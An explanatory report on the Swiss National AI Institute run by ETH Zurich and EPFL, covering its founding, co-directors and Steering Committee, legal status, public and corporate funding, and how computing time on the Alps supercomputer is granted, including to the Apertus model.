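# The Swiss National AI Institute of ETH Zurich and EPFL

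## What is the Swiss National AI Institute, and why was it created?

The Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) is a joint institute of ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities. It links the universities' AI centers and operates the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that trains large AI models on a public supercomputer and releases them for others to use. The universities announced the institute on 3 October 2024, according to a news agency report of that date in The Swiss Times, *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024).

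ETH Zurich and EPFL, not parliament, created the institute, despite the word "National" in its name. The universities' executive boards approved it, according to the founding announcement, published on the federal institutions' joint platform Sciena as *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The announcement mentions no separate act of the government.

### The institutions around it

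ETH Zurich and EPFL, in Lausanne, are two of the six federal institutions in the ETH Domain. The other four are research institutes: the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), WSL (forest, snow and landscape research), Empa (materials science) and Eawag (aquatic science). The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) lists all six on its page *ETH Domain*.

According to SERI, the ETH Board supervises the six institutions, divides the federal money among them and signs four-year target agreements with them. It also turns strategic objectives from the Federal Council, the Swiss government, into objectives for each institution. The Board granted the Swiss AI Initiative CHF 20 million for 2025–2028.

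Each university has its own AI center. The ETH AI Center opened in October 2020 with 29 professors from seven departments as core members and a fellowship programme for young researchers, according to *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* (2020), an article from ELLIS, a European network of AI research groups. EPFL opened its center three years later to coordinate AI research, teaching and outside partnerships across the university. On 5 December 2023, the investment promotion agency GGBA reported the launch in *EPFL's new AI Center to pioneer AI research and collaboration in Switzerland*.

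The institute's computing power comes from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, which is part of ETH Zurich. Its main machine, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with a GPU, the type of chip that AI training needs in large numbers. ETH Zurich's *New research infrastructure* (2024) dates the official inauguration of Alps to 14 September 2024. Alps ranked sixth on the June 2024 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, before CSCS had finished expanding it.

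### From a funding request to an institute

Every four years the Federal Council asks parliament for money for education, research and innovation through the ERI Dispatch. In June 2023 it opened a public consultation on the dispatch for 2025–2028, with a planned ceiling of about CHF 29.7 billion. AI was a small part of the draft. SERI (SBFI in German) reports in its official summary of the replies, *Förderung von Bildung, Forschung und Innovation in den Jahren 2025–2028* (2024), that the Green Liberal Party asked why the research goals included sustainability, digital transformation and the European Space Agency but not AI.

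On 21 September 2023, three days before the consultation closed, the ETH Board asked the Federal Council for a special dispatch on AI with its own funding. The Board argued in *ERI Dispatch 2025–2028* (2023) that Switzerland would lose ground to other countries unless it pooled its strengths in AI and built the infrastructure for research, teaching and the transfer of knowledge to industry. In the same release, the Board objected to its ordinary budget. The draft ERI dispatch allowed the ETH Domain nominal growth of 1.6% a year, while the Board wanted 2.5% after inflation, and planned cuts threatened to reduce its funding by more than CHF 80 million a year starting in 2024. A special dispatch would have funded AI without drawing on that budget.

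The universities meanwhile launched the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023, less than three months after the Board's request. They wanted to train new large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and to bring in about a dozen Swiss universities and research institutes. More than 75 professors had already signed up. According to the launch text, later reposted as the EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), ten million GPU hours were also set aside for the first twelve months on Alps, which was not yet in service. A GPU hour is one GPU running for one hour.

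The institute followed ten months later. By then the ETH Board had agreed to its CHF 20 million, and the executive boards of both universities had given their approval, though the announcement gives no date for this. In October 2024 the universities listed the ETH Board, themselves and third parties as sources of money, but no special federal dispatch. However the Federal Council responded to the ETH Board's 2023 request, the federal money in the founding plan came through the Board. When the Board divided up the funds for 2025, it reported in *Planned cuts in the ETH Domain affect strategically important projects* that the initiative would get less than first anticipated.

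### The founding mission

The universities gave SNAI several tasks in the announcement, and these differ a good deal in how far an outsider can check them.

SNAI's most concrete goal was to develop Switzerland's first national foundation model for languages. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. The initiative released such a model, Apertus, in September 2025. The universities never defined "national", but the natural reading is a general-purpose model that Swiss public institutions build for use across the country.

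The universities also described building models with over 50 billion parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns during training, as an opportunity, but they set no date for it. A parameter count is easy to verify once a model is public, but size alone is a weak measure of a model, since a smaller one with better data or longer training can perform better.

The announcement cites estimates that only a few hundred people in the world know how to develop the largest models, so SNAI would train specialists for universities and companies. Training programmes can be counted, such as the postdoctoral fellowship that EPFL's AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative offer together, which has a deadline of 9 November 2026 for its third call. But the founders named neither a target nor a starting figure, so nobody can check whether the training has succeeded. Counting trainees would also credit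 SNAI with people whom the centers would have trained anyway, because the ETH AI Center was already recruiting fellows four years before SNAI existed.

Outsiders can partly check openness by seeing whether the researchers have published a model's weights (the learned values of its parameters), its training code and its data. The pledge on Sciena is to open-source models "whenever possible", with no rule for deciding when it is possible. At the launch of the initiative, Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, had asked for more, saying that everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained, what data went into them and how they arrive at their results. Good documentation can explain the training and the data. Explaining the results is much harder, because even someone who has all of a model's weights cannot simply read off why it gave a particular answer.

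The universities also said the model would be aligned with "Swiss values", and gave trustworthiness, open source and transparency as examples. Open source and transparency describe how a developer releases a model and are not especially Swiss. Trustworthiness could mean almost anything without a test. Checking the promise would require a list of values and a way to score a model's answers against it, and the universities supplied neither.

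The first item in the announcement, a "national perspective" on AI research, education and innovation, is also the vaguest. It might mean broad participation. An early version of the initiative's website listed members well beyond the two founders, including the University of Zurich and its hospital, the universities of applied sciences ZHAW and HES-SO, and the research institutes Idiap and IDSIA. But the list doesn't show who sets the priorities, and researchers from ETH Zurich and EPFL fill SNAI's own bodies in equal numbers.

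### How the institute and the initiative relate

SNAI is the organisation that operates the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that predates it. People often confuse the two, and the official pages do not make the distinction clear.

ETH Zurich and EPFL created SNAI around an existing programme, the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative's early website described it as co-led by the two universities, with a first phase running to September 2024, and did not mention SNAI. The initiative already had a steering committee, professors in charge of foundation models for the sciences, health, education, climate and robotics, and others working on general problems such as security, privacy and the alignment of AI with human aims. The people involved in SNAI were also largely the same. The universities counted over 75 professors in the initiative in December 2023 and said that SNAI would draw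 on over 70 from its first day. Alexander Ilic, who had coordinated the initiative, became one of SNAI's two executive directors.

On its current website, the Swiss AI Initiative calls itself the first initiative of SNAI. It is the institute's first programme, but the description could wrongly suggest that SNAI started it.

The sources are even less clear about funding. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* says the universities created SNAI "thanks to the investment of 20m", but later says that CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain supports the initiative. The founding announcement mentions only one such sum, which the ETH Board allocated to the initiative. SNAI was also to receive funding from the two universities and third parties. Similarly, the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI* calls the telecoms company Swisscom a strategic partner of SNAI, while the initiative's own website calls it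 a strategic partner of the initiative. Both descriptions may be fair, since one body operates the other, but they make it hard to tell what belongs to which.

In practice the two names are used somewhat differently. Researchers apply to the initiative for computing time, while agreements with other institutions can carry the institute's name. In January 2026, for example, SNAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The partners agreed to explore joint open-source models, methods for evaluating models and exchanges of researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

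SNAI did not absorb the AI centers either. The universities said at the founding that all the centers involved would keep their local programmes. EPFL's list of industry partners supports this, as the watchmaker Audemars Piguet is a member of SNAI and, separately, of the EPFL AI Center's own partnership programme. A project at either center is therefore not automatically a SNAI project.

### Why the founders wanted it

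In 2023, the ETH Board argued mostly that Switzerland needed to keep up with other countries. At the initiative's launch that December, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, gave another reason, saying that science had to lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". He believed Switzerland could keep its research independent and preserve its digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital technology it relies on, only if science led. There was also a practical reason, as Switzerland was about to switch on a supercomputer suited to AI. Such machines were scarce and mostly in the hands of a few large companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative aims for global leadership in AI*, which drew on the universities' release.

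The Swiss AI Initiative's *Call for Large Grants*, an invitation to researchers that opened on 28 February 2025, states this worry most fully. The initiative objected to the "centralization of this key technology by a small set of private companies", which it saw as a risk to the transparency and reliability of AI systems, to intellectual property and personal data, and to the fit between AI and society's values. If a company keeps its training data and methods secret, outsiders cannot examine how its model was made or find out whether their own work and data were used, and they have little say in how it behaves. The initiative proposed building AI capacity in public institutions and publishing the results. It considered this urgent because it expected the next five years to set the norms for AI.

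The universities did not mention this fear of private control when they announced SNAI. They wrote about productivity, heavy investment by other nations, standards for safe AI and the shortage of specialists. The fear is therefore a documented reason for the initiative, but only indirectly a reason for the institute.

The better-documented reason for creating the institute is permanence. Wolfrum called SNAI "a strong long-term commitment". The initiative had begun with a one-year allotment of computing time, and its first phase was due to end in September 2024. SNAI was launched on 3 October, with new funding to run from 2025 to 2028. These dates also suggest that the programme now needed a standing organisation to run it, which would explain why two universities that were already cooperating founded a new institute.

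It is unclear how much sovereignty the arrangement can deliver. Alps is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine that uses Nvidia chips, and both companies are American. Swiss institutions do not need a technology company's permission to decide who uses the computer, what data they train on or what they publish. But they will still have to find a supplier for the next generation of chips.

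## Who runs the institute, and how are decisions made?

ETH Zurich and EPFL run SNAI as equal partners, which they called a co-leadership model in the founding announcement on Sciena. Researchers from each university would fill the institute's supervisory, management and research bodies in equal numbers, and the boards of the two AI centers would take part. The universities said they wanted to keep the organisation lean. Using existing boards may help, but it isn't obvious that sharing all the institute's bodies between two universities would.

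The universities did not list these bodies or say what each may decide. Far more is public about the Swiss AI Initiative, because it names its Steering Committee members on its website. Most of the public information about decisions at SNAI is therefore about decisions in the initiative.

### The co-directors

The universities put two executive co-directors, Alexander Ilic and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche, in charge of operations. Ilic was executive director of the ETH AI Center, and Schwiderski-Grosche held the same post at the EPFL AI Center.

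Ilic and Schwiderski-Grosche are probably still SNAI's co-directors, though neither university seems to have said so publicly in 2026. Swissinfo described Ilic as head of ETH Zurich's AI center on 31 December 2025, and the EPFL AI Center still listed Schwiderski-Grosche as its executive director in May 2026. The universities apparently chose them because they led those centers, so it is unlikely that either has left SNAI but kept the other job.

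In February 2025 the ETH AI Center (2025) advertised for a co-director of its own, citing SNAI's launch as a reason to expand its leadership team. The person in that post helps run the center in Zurich and is not one of SNAI's two co-directors.

People more senior than the co-directors seem to be involved in agreements with outside partners. When SNAI signed its memorandum with Stanford in January 2026, Stanford HAI quoted a vice president from each university, Annette Oxenius of ETH Zurich and Stéphanie Lacour of EPFL, but neither co-director. Press releases tend to quote the most senior person available, so this is weak evidence of who made the decision.

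The leadership above SNAI has also changed quickly. Oxenius now holds the post that Christian Wolfrum had when the universities founded SNAI. Pierre Dillenbourg, then EPFL's vice president for academic affairs, spoke for the university at the founding. Ambrogio Fasoli took over Dillenbourg's post in 2025 and, according to the ETH Board (2026), was due to leave it on 31 March 2026, with no permanent successor yet in place.

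### The Steering Committee

The professors who direct the research have been a steadier group. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* page, the Steering Committee sets the initiative's strategic direction, shapes its areas of activity and decides how to allocate its resources. In July 2026 it had six voting members:

- **ETH Zurich:** Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra
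- **EPFL:** Martin Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut

Joost VandeVondele of the supercomputing centre CSCS attends as an observer without a vote.

An older version of the Swiss AI Initiative website lists a committee of four, with Klimovic and Krause for ETH Zurich and Jaggi and Bosselut for EPFL. All four are still on it, and Mishra and Frossard have since joined. Mishra had helped lead the initiative's climate research, and Frossard is one of the founders of the EPFL AI Center.

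According to the older site, the committee also had the power to appoint the scientific leads, the researchers in charge of each area. The current page leaves this out, although "shaping the activity areas" could well include it.

Only ETH Zurich and EPFL have a vote, although researchers from more than ten Swiss institutions take part in the initiative. The older site grouped these institutions under the heading "Swiss AI Assembly" but listed no powers for it. Giving CSCS a vote would not extend voting beyond the two universities, because CSCS belongs to ETH Zurich. It would put ETH Zurich's side ahead by four to three.

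### What equal voting means

The initiative states only that the two universities have equal voting power. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, a proposal needs four of the six votes, so the three professors from one university need the support of at least one colleague from the other. The same was true of the older committee, where a majority was three out of four. Enlarging the committee added expertise without changing this balance.

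An even number of votes also makes ties possible. The committee could split three against three along university lines, but it could also split across them, for example if two professors from ETH Zurich and one from EPFL wanted to give more computing time to health research and the other three preferred robotics. It would then need a further rule, and the choice of rule matters:

- **A tie counts as a rejection.** Either university could then block any proposal if its three members voted together. That does little harm when the proposal is for a new research area, which can wait. It is worse for computing time, because nobody can save an unused GPU hour for later.
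- **The chair has a casting vote.** This would give the chair's university an advantage, unless the chair alternated between the two. The initiative does not name a chair.
- **Someone more senior decides.** SNAI's co-directors also come one from each university, so they could disagree in the same way, and so could the two university presidents. The first authority above both universities is the ETH Board, which is an unlikely place to settle a dispute over a research project.

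If a member from one university misses a meeting, the other university has three votes to two, so equal power also depends on a rule about proxies or how many members must be present.

Neither the universities nor the initiative appears to have published a charter, statutes or a rule for breaking ties. The committee may have internal rules, and six professors who know each other well may seldom need a formal vote. But outsiders cannot tell what would happen if the two universities seriously disagreed.

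The committee's members also have a possible conflict of interest, because they take part in the research they oversee. In the first phase, Klimovic, Jaggi and Bosselut each helped to lead a research area while they sat on the committee that appointed the leads. Five of the six current voting members, all except Klimovic, are on the Swiss AI Initiative's list of *Swiss AI Members*, researchers who have received its grants.

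This is hard to avoid in a small country, because many of the people who best understand the work use Alps themselves. Committees usually have members step aside when their own projects come up. This committee may do so too, but the initiative's description of it doesn't mention such a rule.

### The executive committee

The initiative also has an executive committee, made up of Ilic, who co-directs SNAI, and Martin Rajman. SNAI's other co-director, Schwiderski-Grosche, is not a member. The older site listed Ilic as the initiative's coordination lead and Rajman as the deputy, so the committee looks like a new name for an arrangement that predates SNAI.

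The simplest explanation is that Ilic and Schwiderski-Grosche manage the institute as a whole, while Ilic and Rajman run the initiative day to day. In their public descriptions, the universities do not confirm this or say whether the executive committee answers to the co-directors, the Steering Committee or both.

The Swiss AI Initiative currently lists Rajman under the ETH AI Center, probably by mistake. The older site placed Rajman at EPFL, and if the current listing were right, both members of the executive committee would come from ETH Zurich, contrary to the principle of equal staffing. The current page is also inconsistent elsewhere, labeling both executives "Steering Committee" without including them among that committee's members.

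### How the first phase organised the research

In its first phase, the initiative divided its research into "verticals" and "horizontals". Each vertical was meant to produce a foundation model for one domain, such as health or education. The horizontals covered problems common to all large models, such as security and efficient training.

| Type | Area | Scientific leads |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Sciences | Brbic, Schwaller, Marinkovic |
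| Vertical | Health | Rätsch, Salathé, Fellay |
| Vertical | Education | Käser, Sachan |
| Vertical | Sustainability and climate | Mishra, Schemm, Hoefler, Salzmann |
| Vertical | Robotics and egocentric vision (images from the viewpoint of a person or robot) | Alahi, Pollefeys, Katzschmann |
| Horizontal | Fundamentals of foundation models | Yang, He, Zdeborova, Flammarion |
| Horizontal | Alignment of AI with human aims | Ash, Gulcehre |
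| Horizontal | Security, privacy and red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) | Troncoso, Tramèr |
| Horizontal | Multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) | Cotterell, Zamir |
| Horizontal | Tools and infrastructure for scaling | Klimovic, Falsafi |
| Horizontal | Advanced language models | Bosselut, Jaggi, Schlag |

The 30 leads and the participating research groups were responsible for progress in their areas. Several areas had leads from both universities. For instance, Tanja Käser of EPFL and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zurich co-led education, and Elliott Ash of ETH Zurich and Caglar Gulcehre of EPFL co-led alignment.

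The initiative said it had five horizontals but listed six. In August 2026 the EPFL AI Center still described five verticals and five horizontals, without naming them or their leads. The basic structure seems to have continued after the first phase, but it is unclear whether the same people are still in charge. The initiative now also offers computing time through open calls, so researchers can propose projects outside these core activities.

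### Legal status and staff

SNAI very probably has no legal personality, so it could not own property, sign a binding contract or go to court in its own right. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (1991), which governs the ETH Domain, gives legal personality to ETH Zurich, EPFL and the domain's four research institutes, but SNAI is not among them. Adding another research institute to the domain requires an ordinance from the Federal Assembly, the Swiss parliament, while SNAI needed only the approval of the two universities' executive boards.

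SNAI is most likely based on a cooperation agreement, but the universities do not appear to have published one. The Swiss AI Initiative describes SNAI as "a partnership between the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center", and the act allows the universities to sign cooperation agreements with other institutions. The act also allows them to set up companies, but there is no sign that they created a separate legal entity for SNAI.

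SNAI has no legal personality, and neither does the ETH Domain itself, as the Federal Finance Administration notes. A company that signs a contract with SNAI would therefore legally be dealing with ETH Zurich, EPFL or both. SNAI is also easier to close than a research institute such as Empa. Parliament would have to act to close Empa, whereas the two universities could presumably dissolve SNAI themselves, subject to any agreement between them. The "long-term commitment" that Wolfrum promised in 2024 therefore depends more on the universities' continued support than on law.

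SNAI also seems to rely on the centers for staff. In May 2026 the ETH AI Center (2026) advertised for an associate to its directors. The associate's tasks would include managing SNAI's governance meetings with colleagues from EPFL.

The ETH AI Center also advertised for an *Academic Programs Lead* to run SNAI's programme of starting grants for GPU time, from announcing the calls to handling the decisions. The lead would report to the center's executive director. Both contracts were for one year, and the center intended to extend them. In both cases a center employee does the institute's work, though SNAI may also have a few employees of its own.

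SNAI does not appear to publish a budget or an annual report either. The universities report on their own activities, and SNAI's role can be hard to see in those reports. In the introduction to EPFL's *Annual Report 2025*, the university's president, Anna Fontcuberta i Morral, singled out the Apertus language model from the year's initiatives. The introduction credits EPFL and ETH Zurich with developing it and does not mention SNAI.

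### Who oversees SNAI

Public oversight of SNAI is indirect, through the two universities. Parliament has ultimate oversight of the ETH Domain and monitors how the Federal Council manages it, according to SERI's *Federal Council’s Strategic Objectives for the ETH Domain*. The ETH Board passes the Federal Council's objectives on to each university through an agreement, and the universities' executive boards are accountable for their AI centers' work, including work for SNAI.

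The Federal Council's objectives for 2025–2028 include several that bear directly on SNAI's work. The Council wants the ETH Domain to open its research infrastructure to the whole research community and to work more closely with cantonal universities and universities of applied sciences. It also made digital transformation a priority. Parliament could use these aims to judge whether a programme that two universities control serves the rest of the country.

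Each year the ETH Board approves a consolidated report and sends it to the Federal Council, which reports to parliament and the public. The Federal Audit Office reviewed and certified the ETH Domain's reporting for 2023, according to the ETH Board.

This scrutiny is serious, but it covers the whole domain, for which parliament authorised about CHF 11 billion for 2025–2028. The Board's CHF 20 million for the initiative is less than 0.2% of that. A reader could learn from such reports whether the domain's accounts are in order, but might learn little about how SNAI chose its projects.

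The Swiss Federal Assembly requires ETH Zurich and EPFL to set binding rules on scientific integrity for their members, with penalties under employment law. Their researchers remain subject to these rules when they work for SNAI, whatever the institute's legal status.

The ETH Board supervises ETH Zurich and EPFL and granted the CHF 20 million for the initiative they run. The presidents of both universities are automatically members of the Board, and the Federal Council elects the other nine. The act requires the Board to take measures against conflicts of interest, and the two presidents cannot outvote the other nine members.

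## Who pays for it, and who gets the money and computing time?

The largest published funding for SNAI's work is the ETH Board's CHF 20 million for the Swiss AI Initiative, an average of CHF 5 million a year from 2025 to 2028. The public also funds computing time on Alps, which is probably worth more than the cash.

### A smaller grant than planned

The ETH Board had expected to give the initiative more, but its own funding shrank. On 7 March 2024, seven months before the universities announced SNAI, the Board reported that the ETH Domain would have about CHF 100 million a year less than planned from 2025, and as much as CHF 200 million less in 2025 itself.

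The federal government made these cuts to try to balance its budget. In its dispatch for 2025–2028, the Federal Council planned to spend CHF 29.2 billion on education, research and innovation, half a billion less than the ceiling it had proposed in 2023. It cut the federal contribution to the ETH Domain for 2025 by CHF 100 million, and cut spending that the law does not fix in advance by a further 1.4%.

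The size of the cut is unknown because the Board did not publish the sum it originally had in mind for the initiative, and it gave no figure in its earlier request for a special dispatch on AI. The CHF 20 million is probably the reduced amount, because the universities described the funding as recently secured when they announced it in October 2024. The figure does not appear to have changed since then, as the Swiss AI Initiative was still giving it during its call for projects in August and September 2026.

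AI did better than some of the Board's other plans. The Board shelved its calls for joint projects on health, advanced materials and responsible digital transformation, and it ruled out new national research infrastructure for now.

### What the computing time is worth

CSCS gave the initiative ten million GPU hours at the start. That would keep a single GPU busy for about 1,100 years, according to Immo Invest's *A global centre for artificial intelligence*. Ten thousand GPUs, nearly all of Alps's main AI chips, would use those hours in about six weeks.

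The Swiss AI Initiative plans to distribute 10–20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration*. Ten thousand chips running without a break supply 87.6 million GPU hours a year. The Alps supercomputer has slightly more chips than that, so the planned amount is about 11–21% of its annual capacity. The share of usable hours is somewhat higher, because supercomputers need downtime for maintenance.

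The computing time is harder to price. The best guide is what PSI, one of the ETH Domain's research institutes, pays for its researchers' share of CSCS's machines. Its 2026 budget of CHF 100,000 covers 35,600 hours on Grace Hopper nodes, which have four chips each, so it pays about CHF 0.70 per GPU hour. At that price, the hours on offer for 2026 are worth CHF 7–14 million, compared with an average of CHF 5 million a year from the ETH Board.

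An outside customer would pay far more than PSI, a long-standing partner of CSCS. At a commercial rate of $6–10 per GPU hour, roughly ten times PSI's price, the same hours would be worth $60–200 million. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed that rate in *Rewiring Democracy Now* in February 2026 to estimate what Apertus would have cost a commercial buyer.

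The electricity bill gives a minimum cost for computing time. Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, expected the centre to use 90 gigawatt hours in 2025 at a cost of CHF 20.7 million, according to slides published with VandeVondele's *The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS)* (2025). If the Grace Hopper chips used all of it, each GPU hour would need about CHF 0.22 of electricity, and ten million hours would need over CHF 2 million. Schulthess also estimated that Alps would have cost CHF 400 million if CSCS had not ordered it in 2020.

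Taxpayers also pay for most of this, because the federal government funds CSCS's research service through ETH Zurich and a national high-performance computing programme. The ETH Board's CHF 20 million is therefore only part of what the initiative costs the public.

ETH Zurich and EPFL also contribute, partly through the staff of their AI centers, but do not appear to have published an amount. Industry partnerships and donations also fund the initiative, according to the EPFL AI Center.

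### What companies pay and what they get

Four companies have joined SNAI. Swisscom is a strategic partner, while Audemars Piguet, the private bank Julius Baer and Google are industry members.

According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Industry Partnerships*, members get one contact person for both universities, a presence at events, visibility as a member, and access to talent through challenges and student or research projects. Strategic partners get all of this over several years, and can also donate to fellowship programmes and set up a "research wallet", a pot of money for joint research. Small and medium-sized companies can join a separate circle with meetings and teaching materials on how to use models such as Apertus. The initiative publishes no fees for any of these levels of partnership.

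The companies have not published what they pay either. In *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Swisscom announced its membership and said it wanted closer relations with researchers in generative AI and supercomputing, and to bring their knowledge into industry. The full statement also mentions Swisscom's own Swiss AI platform and its expertise in data, but not how much it pays.

Among the other members, Audemars Piguet is exploring AI in manufacturing, operations and customer service, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI Faster, Further, Together*. Julius Baer was the first financial institution to join. Google's membership builds on earlier funding from Google.org, its charitable arm, for AI research in Switzerland. The collaboration supports work on languages, climate and weather, the evaluation of generative models, and how people interact with AI.

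Google's membership is in tension with the initiative's concern about a few private companies controlling AI, because Google is one of those companies. Google also sells the kind of model that researchers in this collaboration would help evaluate.

The institute justifies working with companies by arguing that research is of little use to society if it stays in the laboratory. The EPFL AI Center argues that partnerships put research into use sooner and bring universities, companies and public institutions together on shared problems. The initiative also says it emphasizes free resources, particularly for start-ups and smaller firms, and companies can download Apertus without joining anything.

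This argument is reasonable but limited. Membership comes with no vote on the Steering Committee, and the published benefits do not include time on Alps. Sanders and Schneier draw a useful contrast with the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that also builds fully open models but relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power. If Google left SNAI, the initiative would still have Alps and the ETH Board's money.

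Companies could still influence research in less formal ways. A research wallet lets a company help choose which questions get money, and a university may hesitate to criticise a donor. The seriousness of this risk depends largely on how much companies give. CHF 100,000 a year from Google would hardly matter to the initiative, while CHF 5 million would match the ETH Board's contribution. The amounts have not been published, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer.

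### How a large grant works

Researchers can apply for large or small grants of computing time. The first call for large grants opened on 28 February 2025, and the Swiss AI Initiative published the full rules.

Applicants formed a team with at least one scientific lead who held a permanent or tenure-track job in the ETH Domain. Other members could come from cantonal universities, universities of applied sciences, companies or abroad. The team had to submit a declaration of intent by 24 March, with a provisional title, keywords and a list of members. The full proposal was due a week later.

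The proposal was limited to five pages, excluding references and an appendix. The team explained what it wanted to build, how it would release the results, why the project mattered to Switzerland and others, and what ethical questions it raised. Teams asking for a lot of computing time also had to show that their software worked at a small scale on Alps's Grace Hopper chips. This prevents waste, since a badly written program can tie up thousands of chips while achieving little. But it favoured groups that already knew the machine, because a newcomer had only a month to get access, run tests and write the proposal.

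International experts from outside the initiative then reviewed the proposals, and a panel organised by SNAI assessed them. The selection criteria were:

- scientific excellence, as judged by the outside experts
- the strength of the team and how well its members complemented each other
- the expected impact, including the value of any open models, data or software
- whether the team could finish within a year
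- fit with the call and with the initiative's goals

The initiative did not assign weights to these criteria. It also did not promise successful teams all the hours they had requested, because allocations depended on total demand.

A typical large project might ask for more than 500,000 GPU hours, enough to run 57 GPUs nonstop for a year. The initiative expected teams to use two-thirds of their hours in the first six months, presumably to avoid a rush at the end.

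Teams could also request up to CHF 1 million for staff such as doctoral students, postdocs and engineers. Only institutions in the ETH Domain could receive this money, and applicants had to provide 50% matching funds. The rules do not make clear whether that meant half of the total (CHF 1 million for a CHF 1 million grant) or half of the grant (CHF 500,000). The scientific leads could not pay their own salaries from the grant. The initiative also offered 48 months of work by its own engineers, shared among all projects, with no matching required.

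Each team had to send the initiative a report at the end of the year. The initiative could also ask a team to document its training data in case of a lawsuit or a request from the authorities, and to say "how or if" it would open-source the results. Openness therefore counted in a proposal's favour, but the rules did not strictly require it.

Small grants are simpler than large ones and provide up to 32,000 GPU hours over six months, enough to run about seven chips continuously. The initiative reviews applications every month. At least one key participant must come from a Swiss academic institution, which need not belong to the ETH Domain. Newcomers can also use a small grant to produce the test results that a large proposal needs.

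### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

The initiative has held four calls for large projects. Computing time has remained the main thing it offers, but the money for staff has shrunk and more institutions can now lead a project.

| Call | Deadline for proposals | Who could lead | Money for staff and, from the second call, research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 31 March 2025 | ETH Domain researchers | Up to CHF 1 million per project; about CHF 2 million available in 2025 |
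| Second | 8 September 2025 | ETH Domain researchers | Up to CHF 1 million per project; CHF 2 million in total |
| Third | 31 March 2026 | ETH Domain researchers | Up to CHF 200,000, in exceptional cases |
| Fourth | 14 September 2026 | Researchers at any Swiss public university or research institution | Unclear; at most CHF 200,000, in exceptional cases |

It is not clear whether the first two calls shared a budget of CHF 2 million or had CHF 2 million each. The EPFL AI Center gave that figure for the second call, but the initiative had earlier given it for all of 2025.

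The sharp drop came in the third call, when the EPFL AI Center called allocating GPU hours the "core purpose" and allowed requests for other costs only as an exception. For the fourth call, the center lists computing time as the only funding. The Swiss AI Initiative still offers the CHF 200,000 and the 48 months of engineering help on its submission site, but it labels the September 2026 deadline there as the third call, so the text may be out of date.

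The initiative does not seem to have explained the change. The cuts in federal funding may have contributed, or the initiative may have decided to spend its money on its own engineers. Either way, a team now needs to have most of its staff already. This is a serious limit because large models take a lot of work as well as a lot of chips. Imanol Schlag, one of the leads of Apertus, told Sanders and Schneier that about 20 researchers had worked mainly on the model for six months, and about 80 others had contributed less.

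The fourth call's wider eligibility rules improve access for researchers outside the ETH Domain. A professor at the University of Bern, or a senior researcher there with a doctorate and two years' experience, can now lead a large project. The change also fits the Federal Council's aim of opening the domain's infrastructure to everyone in research. But the initiative widened eligibility only after it had removed most of the money for salaries, so the newly eligible researchers missed the more generous grants.

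Companies could be among the applicants in the first call, but since the second they have been able to take part only as additional partners who neither request nor use resources. In the fourth call, two reviewers from CSCS also check whether a project is ready to run and uses the machine efficiently.

### Who has received grants

The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* lists 17 funded projects and their academic leads. The projects cover subjects including language models, chemistry, radiology, robotics, quantum physics and the weather. Two are explicitly about safety. Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich lead an evaluation framework for the safety and legal compliance of language models, and Robert West of EPFL leads a project on safer ways to train a model from the start.

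Of the 17 projects, ten have a first-named lead from EPFL, five from ETH Zurich, one from the University of Zurich and one from the University of Cambridge. Every project has at least one lead at ETH Zurich or EPFL. None has a lead at PSI, WSL, Empa or Eawag, although researchers at those institutes could apply from the beginning. Without a list of rejected proposals, it is impossible to know whether any of them did.

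Seven of the projects also have at least one current voting member of the Steering Committee among their leads. Martin Jaggi is a lead on three of them. Some members may have joined the committee after their projects won support, and the outside reviews offer some protection against favouritism. That protection would be easier to judge if the initiative published who sat on the selection panels.

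The list doesn't give GPU hours for individual projects, but the EPFL AI Center puts the total for the third call at 8.5 million. If the initiative keeps to its 2026 plan, between 1.5 and 11.5 million hours remain for the fourth call and all of the year's small grants.

### The dispute over Apertus's share

Apertus is the largest known user of the initiative's computing time. Schlag told Sanders and Schneier that the final training run took 6 million GPU hours, and that the total including experiments may have been 10 million, as much as the initiative's whole starting grant. That time would be worth about CHF 7 million at PSI's price. Sanders and Schneier put the commercial value of the computing at $36–100 million.

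The load was also concentrated in a few months. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) reported that training the larger version of Apertus took 4,096 GPUs for three months. That is 38% of the Grace Hopper chips on Alps, close to the roughly 40% given in *Alps* (ISC, 2025), the summary of a talk at a supercomputing conference. Running that many chips nonstop for three months would come to nearly 9 million GPU hours, so some must have been idle or doing other work part of the time.

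In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Schulthess said that a new supercomputer normally fills up gradually, but that Alps was full almost at once, partly because of Apertus, and that demand was still high. Computing time for Apertus therefore usually leaves less for researchers in fields such as materials science, chemistry and astrophysics. The national weather forecast is less affected because MeteoSwiss runs it on a separate set of older chips.

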